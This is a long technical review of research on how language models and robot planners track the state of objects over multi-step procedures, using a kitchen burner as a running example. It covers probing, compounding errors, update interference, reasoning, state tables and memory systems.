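Some transformers combine changes layer by layer. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained Pythia and GPT-2 models to follow rearrangements of three or five objects, mostly starting from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. They used a million sequences of 100 rearrangements, and the models had to give the order of the objects after each rearrangement.

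The researchers compared the models' activations with what several possible methods would produce. They found no sign that the models applied the rearrangements one at a time. The results fitted the method of combining changes in ever larger blocks, which earlier theoretical work had shown to be possible. In its ideal form, the activation for rearrangement t in layer l holds the combined effect of the last 2^l rearrangements:

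h(t, l) = a(t − 2^l + 1) … a(t)

At the eighth rearrangement, layer 1 combines rearrangements 7 and 8, layer 2 combines 5 to 8, and layer 3 combines all eight. Applying their combined effect to the known starting order gives the current order.

Some of the models used a shortcut first. Any rearrangement is equivalent to an odd or even number of swaps, and early layers can track whether the total is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. Later layers then work out the rest in blocks. Even the order of the training examples could determine which method a model learned. Models that used the shortcut were generally less accurate on longer sequences, and models with and without it became much less accurate beyond a certain length, usually close to that of the training sequences.

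The models had different tasks, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Tang and colleagues. The permutation models had to produce the full order after every change, so training rewarded them for keeping it up to date. The boxes models had learned mainly to predict ordinary text and code, and had to answer only one question at the end. Tang and colleagues also suggest that, because their instructions name the objects, a model can find them in the text and has less need to build up a state.

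Together, the two studies suggest that a transformer can work out a state at every step, but may do so only when its training or the question requires it. Li, Guo and Andreas do not establish whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

### What a planner may never work out

Suppose a robot's planner works like the models in the boxes study. The following argument then leads to a worrying conclusion:

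1. The model works out the state of a thing only when something in the text calls for it.
2. The robot's software asks the planner for the next action and doesn't mention the right burner.
3. The planner can choose a sensible next action, such as serving the pasta, without knowing whether the burner is on.
4. A rule against leaving a lit burner can change the plan only if the model works out that the burner is lit.

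The planner could therefore serve supper and send the robot out of the kitchen without ever working out that the right burner is on. It would have no representation of the burner's state, which is different from recording the burner as off, or working out that it is on and then not using that information.

This would also undermine the simple check of asking the planner whether the burner is on before the robot leaves. The question itself would prompt the planner to work out the answer, so a correct answer wouldn't show that it had used the burner's state when it planned the robot's departure.

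Li, Cao and Cheung provide the closest evidence from planning. In their task, a model moves along a row of containers and transfers objects until they match a target arrangement. After extra training on the task, Llama 2 13B succeeded 88% of the time, up from 3%. The researchers then probed its activations at the point where it chose its next action. They could recover what the plan required, such as which object to handle next and which direction to move, but mostly not the full arrangement of objects.

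The researchers could still read an object's location at the words that named it, so the information hadn't disappeared. When they changed the task so that a previously irrelevant detail mattered to the goal, models with the extra training encoded that detail too. A planner might therefore keep track of burners if its instructions made kitchen safety part of the goal.

### How well the argument holds up

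The evidence for the first premise comes from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Tang and colleagues also gave them no worked examples in their main experiments, and the models often did badly. When a box's contents had changed once, Llama 3.1 70B listed them exactly 28.8% of the time without examples and 91.3% of the time with two. Part of the gap may come from the format, because the prompt ended in "contains the", which made it hard to answer that a box was empty. But there were signs that examples change how some models do the task, so the same model might keep a better internal record of the boxes' contents when it is doing the task well.

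Words other than a direct question could also make a model look up the burner's state, contrary to the second and third premises. People often write about turning off the stove before leaving the house, so the possible action "leave the kitchen" may make a model look up anything still on, just as "Box 1" makes it look up the contents of Box 1. Serving the pasta is less likely to do this.

As long as the step that turned on the right burner remains in the context window, a transformer can use it when generating any later word. The planner therefore has a chance to take into account that the burner is on every time it chooses an action.

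Written reasoning weakens the argument most. The models in the boxes study had to answer immediately, but many current models can first write a question such as "Is anything still on?" and then work out the answer, even if nobody else has asked it. Tang and colleagues suggest that reasoning also helps by dividing a long text into shorter stretches, because one of the removal signals weakens as the number of instructions grows.

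A reasoning model still has to consider the burner's state, though. If it never does, the mistake is less an inability to track the burner than a failure to treat it as something to check. The argument is therefore plausible for a planner that gives its next action directly, but much less plausible for one that reasons at length about what could go wrong.

### An experiment that could decide it

Researchers could test the argument on a planner whose activations they can read and change. They would need pairs of kitchen procedures that differ only in whether the right burner is still on at the end, with several unrelated steps after the burner is last mentioned. They would probe for the burner's state just before the planner chooses its next action and again just before it answers a direct question about the burner. As in Liu's study, they should also run the probe on the unprocessed words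 to check that the probe isn't doing the tracking itself.

An intervention would complete the test. When the burner is on but the planner is about to leave the kitchen, the researchers would add the "burner on" signal to its activations and see whether it turns the burner off instead. The most useful patterns would be these:

| State when answering the question | State when choosing the action | Effect of adding "burner on" | Likely explanation |
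|---|---|---|---|
| on | not readable | turns the burner off | it hadn't worked out the state |
| on | on | still leaves | it had the state but didn't act on it |
| off | off | turns the burner off | it had lost track |

The intervention is important because the model may still represent a state in a form the probe can't read. If adding the signal changes the action, the planner probably wasn't using that information before. The researchers should also repeat the test with written reasoning to see whether the state becomes readable only after the model mentions the burner.

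Much of the method for the burner experiment already exists. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trained linear probes on language-model agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, and tested them at different layers and time steps. It also steered the agents towards success by changing their activations, using the differences between successful and failed runs. The burner experiment would instead need the differences between runs that end with the burner on and runs that end with it off.

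## What happens as the procedure gets longer

Language models usually become less accurate as a procedure gets longer. But a procedure can be longer in several ways, and a model may handle one well and another badly.

### Four ways to make supper longer

The eleven-step supper could grow in any of these ways:

- It could contain more text, such as a page about the history of the sauce, while nothing in the kitchen changes.
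- It could contain more updates, as when the cook turns the left burner off and on again ten times.
- It could involve more entities, such as six burners and two ovens.
- It could leave a longer gap after the last mention of an entity. The cook might light the right burner in step 7 and serve supper in step 90.

In ordinary instructions, the number of updates tends to grow along with the length of the text and other factors, so researchers can't tell from falling accuracy alone which one is responsible. They have to change one and hold the others steady, for example by comparing a text with many updates to an equally long text in which no object changes state.

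### A small chance of error at every step

The simplest account of the decline is that small errors add up. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and every step has to be right, then after n steps

accuracy = p^n

| Chance of getting one step right | 11 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
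| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, use this formula to explain why language models become incoherent in long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from it. They solve for the number of steps H at which accuracy falls to a chosen level s:

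H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at 50%, a model that gets 99% of steps right can handle procedures of up to about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can handle about 693. The improvement is less than one percentage point and would barely show on a one-step test, but it makes the longest procedure the model can handle ten times as long.

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant, that errors are independent and that no error ever goes away. The last assumption often fails, because p^n is the chance of never having made a mistake, which can be much lower than the chance of being right at the end. Suppose a model misses one update in a hundred, at random, and a single thing changes a hundred times:

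| What changes | When the final answer is right | Chance of that |
|---|---|---|
| A burner that the text explicitly turns on or off | the model caught the last change | 99% |
| A burner with a single on/off button | the model missed an even number of presses | 57% |
| A pot that gains one cup of water at a time | the model missed nothing | 37% |

Accuracy follows p^n only for the pot. Set updates erase earlier mistakes about the first burner. A second mistake about the button cancels the first, so accuracy for the button falls towards 50% instead of zero. The burners and the fridge in the supper change only through set updates, so the formula overstates how hard they are to track.

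### A running total

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Mistakes carry over because each new total is calculated from the previous one.

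The main experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models from 2025, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce that result.

The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting an addition as right if it followed from the model's previous total, even when that total was wrong. This score fell as the conversation went on, so the error rate per turn was rising.

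Models looked up numbers and added them almost perfectly over many turns when they didn't have to carry a total from one turn to the next. When the researchers supplied each number and the model only had to add it to its own running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when the model also had to look up the number.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The error rate could rise because the conversation gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

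The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Adding errors to the history reduced it further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, handled an error-free history almost perfectly, but past errors still lowered their accuracy. This may be because the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

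Something similar may happen outside arithmetic. The researchers read published records of failed agent runs and estimated that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, the simulated household, resembled this effect. The figure is a rough judgement and includes agents that kept repeating a plan that hadn't worked.

In the running-total task, reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors on later accuracy. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether none or all of the earlier answers were wrong. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

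Hiding older turns from a model that didn't reason also helped. That works for a running total, because the latest total sums up everything before it. In a cooking procedure, the hidden turns could include the only step that mentions lighting the right burner. The system would then need a separate record of the state. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) finds that, beyond a length that depends on the model, such a record is more durable than a long context.

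### Fifty steps can be easy or hard

Procedures of the same length can differ in difficulty even when their steps look alike. Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, gave models arbitrary rules such as "From cat, on action red, go to desk". On each turn the model received an action and had to report the new state. One set of rules had 2 states and 40 actions, and another had 40 states and 2 actions, so both contained 80 rules.

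After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100% with 40 states but about 50% with 2. The researchers suggest that the lower score came from trouble picking the right rule out of 40 similar ones. The 50% is hard to interpret because the paper defines its score in two ways. If every step had to be right, 50% corresponds to an error rate of about 1.4% per step. If only the latest state counted, a model could get 50% by guessing between the two states.

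Accuracy collapsed when a turn contained two actions instead of one, but largely recovered when the models could write out the intermediate state. The tests covered Gemini 2.5 Flash and several Qwen models, all from 2025 or earlier.

### Ninety-five steps of arithmetic

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the steepest declines in accuracy. Each procedure starts with two numbers and defines new ones step by step, as in S5 = S4 / S2, and the model must return the last number. The average accuracy of 15 open models fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95 steps.

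The compounding formula fits this curve badly. An accuracy of 63% after 5 steps implies that a model gets about 91% of steps right, and at that rate its accuracy after 95 steps would be 0.02%. The actual accuracy is a thousand times higher, partly because it is an average of weak models that fail within a few steps and strong ones that are often still right at the end. Some models also reached the correct result despite a wrong intermediate step.

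Much of the decline comes from missing or misformatted final answers and from arithmetic slips, rather than from failures of tracking. At 95 steps, 43% of errors were failures to give a final answer in the required form, up from 29% at 5 steps. Panda and colleagues also checked the intermediate results of the ten models that usually showed them, and found that the most common first mistake was an arithmetic slip. Tracking mistakes, such as using the wrong earlier value or skipping a step, rose from 22.5% of first mistakes in the shortest procedures to 36.3% in the longest.

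Accuracy fell from about 60% at 5 to 15 steps to 34% at 85 to 95 steps even in procedures whose values all stayed below 100. The decline therefore isn't due only to the very large numbers that repeated multiplication can produce, which are hard to handle however well a model tracks the steps.

The study is one of the few to vary the gap separately. In the easiest version, each step uses only the latest result and one of the starting numbers. In the hardest, a step can use results from up to seven steps back. Average accuracy was about 24 points lower in the hardest version, but the longer gap may not explain the whole difference, because the model also has more values to confuse with one another.

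The newest models did far better than average. DeepSeek V3.2 was right 96.8% of the time on the easiest settings, across procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Panda and colleagues did not test any commercial models.

### Twenty things at once

The formula works surprisingly well when n is the number of things to track instead of the number of steps. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes experiments from 2023 in which ChatGPT tracked ten boxes and ten keys as somebody opened the boxes and took the keys. Each step changed the state of one box and one key, and the model had to list all twenty states.

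After two worked examples, ChatGPT got 92% of the individual states right but only 22% of the complete lists. If each state had an independent 92% chance of being right, all twenty would be right 19% of the time, close to the observed 22%. The 92% is only two points above what a model would score by copying a correct list from the previous step, since each step changes two of the twenty states.

Yang then asked for the full list after every step. Once the worked examples ended, the share of fully correct lists soon dropped from 60% to 40%. To check whether the drop happened because more boxes were open by then, Yang replaced the early steps with a description of the state they would have produced. The share of correct final lists rose from 22% to 46%, so having to follow the steps itself caused errors.

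ChatGPT repeated some mistakes from one step to the next and increasingly reported changes to states that no step had affected. Some of these invented changes happened to correct an earlier mistake. In this test, an opened box stays open, so opening it is a write-once update. The commercial models in StateBench handled such updates well over far longer sequences, so the 2023 result is now mainly of historical interest.

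### Is it the text or the updates?

Many long-context tests require a model to find one fact hidden in a long document, which makes the text longer without adding updates. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) varied text length and the number of updates separately. They repeatedly assigned a new value to a variable in each text, then added unrelated lines to reach a chosen length.

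Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) was almost perfect when the value never changed, however long the text. Its accuracy fell as the number of old values rose, even in texts of the same length. In 331 of its 333 errors, it gave an old value of the right variable. GPT-4o and models with about 70 billion parameters stayed accurate through more changes but still made errors after 64, though they made none on equally long texts without changes.

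These are all set updates, but the old values stay in the text and interfere with the latest one. When the smaller models answered with an old value, a probe could usually still read the current one from their activations. Repeating an old value near the question also led to more errors, even when the text clearly labelled it as out of date. With the number of mentions held constant, moving such a reminder closer to the question raised the share of Qwen's answers that gave an old value from 15% to 37%, while GPT-4o gave none in either case. A remark such as "the burner was off earlier" might mislead a small model in the same way.

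*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) finds a similar split in Jev, a recent model that chooses between options in a single pass. Jev found individual records perfectly in texts of up to 20,000 tokens, regardless of where the records appeared. But when the answer depended on several updates, its accuracy dropped from the second update on, and was between 53% and 80% with sixteen updates. Of its 145 wrong answers, 134 gave the right person's state from before the latest update.

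The studies differ in which kind of length they test:

| Study | Newest models | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yang | ChatGPT (2023) | updates and text together |
| Sinha and colleagues | GPT-5 (2025) | updates and text together |
| Samiei and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | updates and text together; separately, the numbers of states and actions |
| Panda and colleagues | Kimi K2.5 (2026) | updates and text together; separately, the gap |
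| *What Can't Jev Decide?* | Jev (2026) | text and updates separately |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | text and updates separately |
| Yen and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | updates and text together |

None of them varies the number of entities alone, though more objects and places did make stories harder for people.

### Reasoning models up to late 2026

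Reasoning has changed the picture more than anything else. Sinha and colleagues also gave models a whole list of words at once and searched for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six words. With it, the leading models of 2025 reached these lengths:

| Model | Longest list | Errors per step, if constant |
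|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column applies the compounding formula to the results. At GPT-5's rate, a model would complete the eleven steps of the supper without a mistake 99.9% of the time. Kitchen steps differ from additions, so this is only a rough indication, but it suggests that accumulated mistakes are unlikely to make a reasoning model lose track of a short, fully stated recipe.

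Repeated set updates are also no longer much of a problem. After 256 changes to a value, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even with brief reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Guo and colleagues also asked four reasoning models to make purchasing and scheduling decisions after up to 96 instructions, some of which revised earlier ones. Each model chose the best action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. The models gave no usable answer on the rest and never clearly acted on outdated information.

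Language models still fail on long chains of swap-like updates. Guo and colleagues wrote warehouse and software logs in which 2,048 operations move items among sixteen slots. Some operations change nothing because they are only tests or because they fail. The models had to output the final contents of one slot.

GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Opus ran out of room before answering in another nine. Both models were right in all 40 cases when the researchers gave them the final contents of the slots. In one failure, Opus correctly traced an item back through 210 moves, then made one mistake that led it to the wrong slot.

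The researchers took four other logs that Sol had failed on and marked every operation as cancelled, keeping the number of tokens the same. Sol then got all four right, so the length of the text wasn't the cause. Sol also got them right when the researchers cancelled only the operations that didn't affect the answer, which suggests that irrelevant changes had been getting in the way. Four cases are too few to be sure, but a household robot's log would also consist mostly of changes unrelated to the burner.

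Delayed effects may make tracking harder. In another set of logs, some operations took effect only once they were confirmed on a later line. Opus 4.8 was right in 12 of 17 of these cases, compared with 16 of 17 when each effect appeared in the log at the point where it happened. The difference could be due to chance.

Yen and colleagues gave the same two models and three other commercial ones inputs of 512,000 tokens. The models were nearly perfect at finding facts, but when they had to track swapped cups, piles of coins or a market's open orders, they often did no better than simple guessing strategies. However, they weren't allowed to use code and could write at most about 16,000 tokens of reasoning, far too few to go through an input that long swap by swap. Many of the reasoning models tested reached that limit.

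The newer results show that the early curves no longer hold for models with enough room to reason. These models used to fail after a handful of steps and now fail only after hundreds or thousands, though most of those steps are of a kind rare in a kitchen. The early curves may still hold for a planner that must choose its next action immediately. Jev, a 2026 model, began to fail at two updates.

In all 31 answers it completed, Opus started from the slot in the question and worked backwards, ignoring everything else. When it ran out of room, it had usually been trying to follow all sixteen slots forwards from the start. Working backwards takes less work, but this pattern suggests a limit for planners, because the method helps only when the model has already identified what to check.

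## Keeping a record of state, and noticing changes nobody saw

A planner can write down the whole state of the kitchen after every step, including values nobody has asked about, such as the state of the right burner, and consult this record before choosing an action. For this to work, the planner has to get each entry right and notice when the kitchen has changed since it wrote the entry.

### One update in four forms

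Step 9 of the supper, "drain the pasta", empties the pot without mentioning it. Before this step, the pot is full and hot, both burners are on and the fridge is open. A system could record the update in any of these forms:

| Form | The update at step 9 | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | "I drained the pasta, so the pot is empty but still hot. Both burners are on and the fridge is open." | The model leaves out the burner, or writes something false and relies on it |
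| State table | Pot: empty, hot. Left burner: on. Right burner: on. Fridge: open. | The model copies a wrong entry into every later table, or the table has no place for an attribute |
| Symbolic model | A program applies the rule "draining X makes X empty" and copies everything else | The rule lacks an effect |
| Trained memory | A list of numbers that the system has learned to compute, and that differs depending on whether the pot is full or empty | Training never taught the system to keep the attribute |

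### Reasoning just before acting

A chain of thought needs no extra software. *MET-Bench* (Cohen and Mooney, 2026) tested its effect with the shell game, in which a ball is under one of three cups and each move swaps two cups. After ten swaps described in text, GPT-4o found the ball 33.0% of the time, no better than chance. When the prompt told it to think step by step, it found the ball 99.0% of the time. None of the nine models did clearly better than chance without this instruction, and five reached at least 94% with it.

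Written reasoning gives a model both extra computation and notes that it can use later. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) separates these two effects. An agent has to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. It starts with the lock status of every file, but a background program then toggles locks and announces only which file it changed. Each toggle is a relative update, like a press of a single on/off button. The announcements always stay in the prompt, while the experiments vary whether the model reasons before each command and whether it can see its earlier reasoning.

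Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one. The rate fell to about 2% when the model reasoned afresh before each command, and keeping its earlier reasoning in the prompt lowered it by only another half a percentage point. Keeping the earlier reasoning helped more in episodes twice as long, where it reduced the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

Old notes could also cause errors. In 75 cases, a note correctly described a file as unlocked, and a later toggle then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of these cases when it could see its notes, compared with 10 when it couldn't. Even with both notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21. In all 21, the same file had been toggled earlier, and numbering the announcements roughly halved such errors, so the model was probably confusing one toggle with another.

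An accurate table of every file's lock and location did not help the model as much as its own reasoning did. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the model acted on the replacement, even though the correct history was still in the prompt. A correct record therefore did not guarantee that these models would act safely. Both models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the leading models may make better use of a table.

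### A table rewritten after every step

*Statler* (Yoneda, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early robot planner built around a state table. One language model, the "world-state reader", reads the table and writes code for the robot's next action. A second model, the "world-state writer", then produces a new table. In one example, the robot puts a dirty cyan block on a clean yellow one. The writer records the cyan block's new location and also marks the yellow block as dirty, a change that the instruction doesn't mention and the robot can't see.

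The researchers tested Statler on three simulated tasks, each with 20 episodes of 5 to 16 instructions. An episode counted as a success only if the system handled every instruction. Statler completed 50% of the episodes that involved moving blocks, 40% of those that involved disinfecting them and 55% of those that involved reasoning about their weights. The same kind of planner without a table never completed an episode. It handled most instructions that didn't depend on earlier steps, but in the disinfection task it handled only 1 of the 20 that did, compared with 15 of 23 for Statler.

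Another version recomputed all the states from the beginning at every step. It completed 25% of the block-moving episodes and 30% of the weight episodes, but in the disinfection task it often ran out of context and completed none. A table avoids this repetition because each update starts from the previous one.

The same feature lets errors persist. Statler's writer sometimes labeled a block clean or dirty when nobody had described its condition, and sometimes marked a block as dirty because another block was on top of it, even when the upper block was clean. If the writer mixed up the burners at step 10 of the supper, it would copy the error into the last table, because the final step doesn't mention the burners.

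A table can also be accurate but incomplete. The supper table has no column for the tap, so it couldn't show that someone had left the tap running after filling the pot. Such omissions matter most in systems that discard the history. In *SKILL.state* (2026), the model receives only the procedure, the current state record and the latest observation. This keeps the prompt short, but if the record has no entry for the tap, the model can't go back to the step that turned it on. Ordinary code checks every change the model proposes. It could reject an impossible change, but probably not a plausible mistake such as "right burner: off". *FlowState* (2026) keeps past states and evidence in storage, and the model can request them.

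### Rules that compute the effects

In a symbolic model, a program applies explicit rules, so the language model doesn't have to work out each update. *PatchWorld* (2026) represents an agent's surroundings this way. Its code implements the common sense law of inertia by copying the whole previous state and then changing only what the action affects. For example, it removes an object from the scene when the agent picks it up.

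Such a program will still have a lit burner on record a hundred steps later, but it computes only the effects in its rules. If the rule for lighting a burner doesn't mention the pot standing on it, the record will list the pot as cold even when it is boiling.

An agent can learn some missing rules from experience. In *EvoBelief* (2026), an agent in the simulated household ALFWorld learned from working with bread that an object becomes cool only if the agent is holding it and standing at the open fridge. It later confirmed the rule with lettuce. When the agent then had to cool a mug and put it in a cabinet, it was holding the mug on the other side of the kitchen. The rule supplied the missing step of going to the fridge.

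The rule's only stated effect is that the object becomes cool. It leaves out the fridge door, which stays open unless another rule or action closes it. An agent that learns mainly from whether its tasks succeed may have little reason to learn such side effects, because a mug in the right cabinet counts as a success whether or not the fridge is open.

### A memory trained on object states

*MOST* (2026) builds the record into the model that moves the robot. In simulation, the system compresses its camera views into one list of numbers every 0.8 seconds. During training, it has to use each list to predict the current subtask and the state of every relevant object, such as "on the counter" or "in hand", so it learns to keep that information in its memory. After training, the robot no longer makes these predictions, but its movements still depend on the memory.

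The experiments compared MOST against two other versions, one without memory and one that remembers past images but wasn't trained on object states or subtasks. They covered 50 household tasks, three longer tasks such as preparing breakfast, and a task in which a real robot had to pack one, two or three bananas and then press a button.

| | No memory | Past images | MOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 household tasks, success | 65.9% | 68.0% | 72.1% |
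| Three long tasks, success | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Three long tasks, average furthest progress | 20.8% | 28.8% | 42.2% |
| Packing bananas, success | 6.7% | 36.7% | 43.3% |

The advantage of remembering states seems to grow with the length of the task. Across 16 of the household tasks, split into four groups by length, MOST's lead over the version with past images was largest in the two groups with the longest tasks. In the three long tasks, which took people an average of 3.8 minutes to demonstrate, MOST got about twice as far as the robot without memory but finished only 6 of 90 attempts.

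On the real robot, MOST and the version with past images differed by two successes in 30 attempts. Most of the improvement there came from having any memory at all. The evidence that training on object states helps is much stronger in simulation.

A version that estimated the state from the current camera views alone succeeded 56% of the time on the 16 tasks, compared with 58% for a version with no memory and 69% for the full system. A robot can't tell from its current view how many bananas it has already moved if they are behind it.

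MOST has a problem similar to the missing column, because its possible states come from a fixed list based on the training data. If the list covers where a pot is but not whether the burner is on, the state training doesn't teach the memory to track the burner.

### When the record and the kitchen disagree

A perfect record of the robot's actions can still give the wrong state. The robot may try to turn the knob to "off" and not notice that its gripper slipped, leaving the burner lit. Someone else may light the left burner. Or the water may boil away without anyone touching anything.

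In the standard mathematical definition, which *Beyond Memory* (2026) uses, a planner's belief gives a probability to every possible state:

b(s) = P(s | h)

Here, s is a possible state of the world and h is everything the agent has done and observed. A belief of this kind can represent uncertainty, unlike an entry that can only be "on" or "off".

Suppose the robot lights the right burner and leaves for an hour, in a home where somebody turns off a forgotten burner within the hour 20% of the time. Its belief that the burner is on should fall from nearly 100% to 80%, even though it has seen nothing new. It then returns, and its camera detects no flame. If the camera misses a lit flame 10% of the time, and correctly detects no flame 95% of the time when the burner is off, the new belief is:

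P(on | no flame detected) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 30%

The look is informative, but a 30% chance of a lit burner is still a good reason to look again.

A belief is stale when it was once right but a later change has made it wrong. A longer history doesn't fix this, because it can contain every past observation without showing which ones are still true.

One way to handle failed actions is to record a change only after seeing evidence of it. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026) describes a robot with a short text memory that works this way. A high-level model reads the memory and the current image, updates the memory if the image shows that a stage is complete, and chooses the next subtask. It condenses the details of a finished stage into a brief note in the past tense.

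With this memory, the average share of stages completed in simulation rose from 30.0% to 40.0% for turning on a radio and from 41.7% to 63.9% for sorting a package. On a real robot moving a block to a plate, it rose from 62.5% to 66.3%, or one more success in 20 trials at each of three stages. When a grasp failed on the real robot, the memory could record that the object wasn't secure, and the robot then opened its gripper and tried again.

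The radio task also shows that a better record can correct a plan without making its execution reliable. Without the memory, the planner planned to put the radio down before pressing its button. With the memory, it correctly planned to press the button, but the press succeeded only 10% of the time.

### Several days in a simulated home

Changes that other people make are harder to record, especially when the robot isn't there. *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this with histories of simulated homes that last several days. Language models wrote what the residents and the robot did and said, and a program checked that each action was possible and updated the home. Some changes happened out of the robot's sight, and the memory systems being tested received only what the robot could have witnessed before each question.

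In one history, Bob sets his weekend coffee routine to 08:30. Late one night he mistakenly sets the coffee timer to 04:00, and in the morning the robot corrects it to 07:00. When asked about the mistake, Mem0, a system that stores memories as pieces of text, answered that Bob had set the timer to 08:30. It had found a prominent memory about coffee but missed the memory of the mistake.

The researchers' own system, ObsMem, keeps separate records of events, states, beliefs and commitments. Each state record contains the entity, attribute, value, source and time, and a new value doesn't erase the old one. The belief record gives each value one of four labels:

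- **Fresh**: the robot saw it, and no known event since then could have changed it.
- **Stale**: the robot only heard about it, or a later event could have changed it.
- **Uncertain**: several later events, or events involving several people, could have changed it.
- **Contradicted**: the robot has evidence against it.

"Stale" is broader here than in the definition above, because it includes values that may still be correct. If the robot lights the right burner itself, the entry for that burner is fresh. The entry becomes stale if the robot later hears that Bob has been cooking, and the robot would then have good reason to check the burner.

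These rules have two gaps that matter in a kitchen. They count events but not time, so the entry for a pot the robot saw steaming an hour ago could still list it as hot and count as fresh. They also depend on the robot noticing some sign of an event. If Bob turns the burner off without the robot noticing, the burner's entry still counts as fresh even though it is now wrong.

ObsMem scored 0.713 out of 1 for answer quality on 310 questions about the histories, compared with 0.575 for A-mem, the best of four existing memory systems. ObsMem answered 69% of the questions fully correctly, and A-mem 53%. ObsMem's lead was largest on questions that required following several state changes, while A-mem did slightly better on questions about time (0.692 to 0.667).

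GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched those of the majority of human graders on 87.5% of a sample of 80. Every system could pass at most five records to the model that wrote the answer. The comparison therefore shows that typed state records can beat other ways of choosing a few memories, but not that they beat giving a strong model the whole history.

The researchers removed the parts of ObsMem one at a time and asked 62 of the questions again to see which parts mattered. Six of these questions were about changes that were hidden until the robot observed them.

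| What they removed | Score, all 62 questions | Score, 6 hidden changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.699 | 0.278 |
| Belief records | 0.651 | 0.000 |
| State records | 0.597 | 0.111 |
| Summaries of episodes | 0.554 | 0.167 |
| The step that selects evidence | 0.435 | 0.000 |

Removing the selection step reduced performance the most, even though all the other records were still available. As with the file locks, storing the right information wasn't enough.

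The belief records seem to matter for hidden changes, but the test had only six questions about them. Each answer earned up to three points, so a score of 0.278 is 5 points out of 18. Even the complete system mostly failed on the changes a household robot would be most likely to miss.

Zhang, Su and colleagues also tested planning, but on only 21 cases. These required an average of 7.6 actions and depended on about three remembered facts, such as whether a container was open. ObsMem's plans scored 0.684 overall and A-mem's scored 0.542. For consistency with the state of the home, they scored 0.721 and 0.566. The paper describes the overall score as the average of four parts, but the parts it lists average 0.697 and 0.556, though the gap between the systems is about 0.14 either way.

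The simulation also made ObsMem's task much easier by identifying every object in its input and marking which events the robot could see. A real robot would have to work these out from its cameras, and any mistakes would end up in the records.

### Seeing a change and still acting on the old state

A model can follow an outdated record even when its prompt also contains the current state. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, asked GPT-4o to cross a grid of safe ice and deadly holes. The prompt contained a complete, accurate list of the current squares and an old map, made before about 14% of the squares changed. GPT-4o died in 74.4% of runs with the old map and in 28.0% without it. When a model first compared the map with the current list and the software removed the entries the model flagged, the death rate fell to 31.6%.

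The old map couldn't have helped here, because GPT-4o could already see the whole grid. But a robot in the hall can't see the burner, so it would lose useful information if it discarded its memory. It would be more practical to check old entries against new observations before the planner uses them.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes a related failure called belief inertia. The agents had no strong belief before they acted, but acting gave them a strong, wrong belief about the result. That belief barely changed when an observation contradicted it. A robot with this problem could turn a knob, see that the flame was still burning and continue as though the burner were off.

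Trained models of the world can have a similar weakness. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that predicts what its cameras will show next. When an early version planned ahead while moving, it tended to continue its own predicted video and ignore the latest real image. The researchers fixed this by making the model start a new prediction from the latest image before planning further.

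Outdated states also cause trouble for agents that use software tools. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 227 tasks in which something changes partway through and spoils the original plan. For example, ticket prices might shift while an agent is buying the cheapest flight. The best model, Claude 4.6 Opus, succeeded on 35.39% of the tasks.

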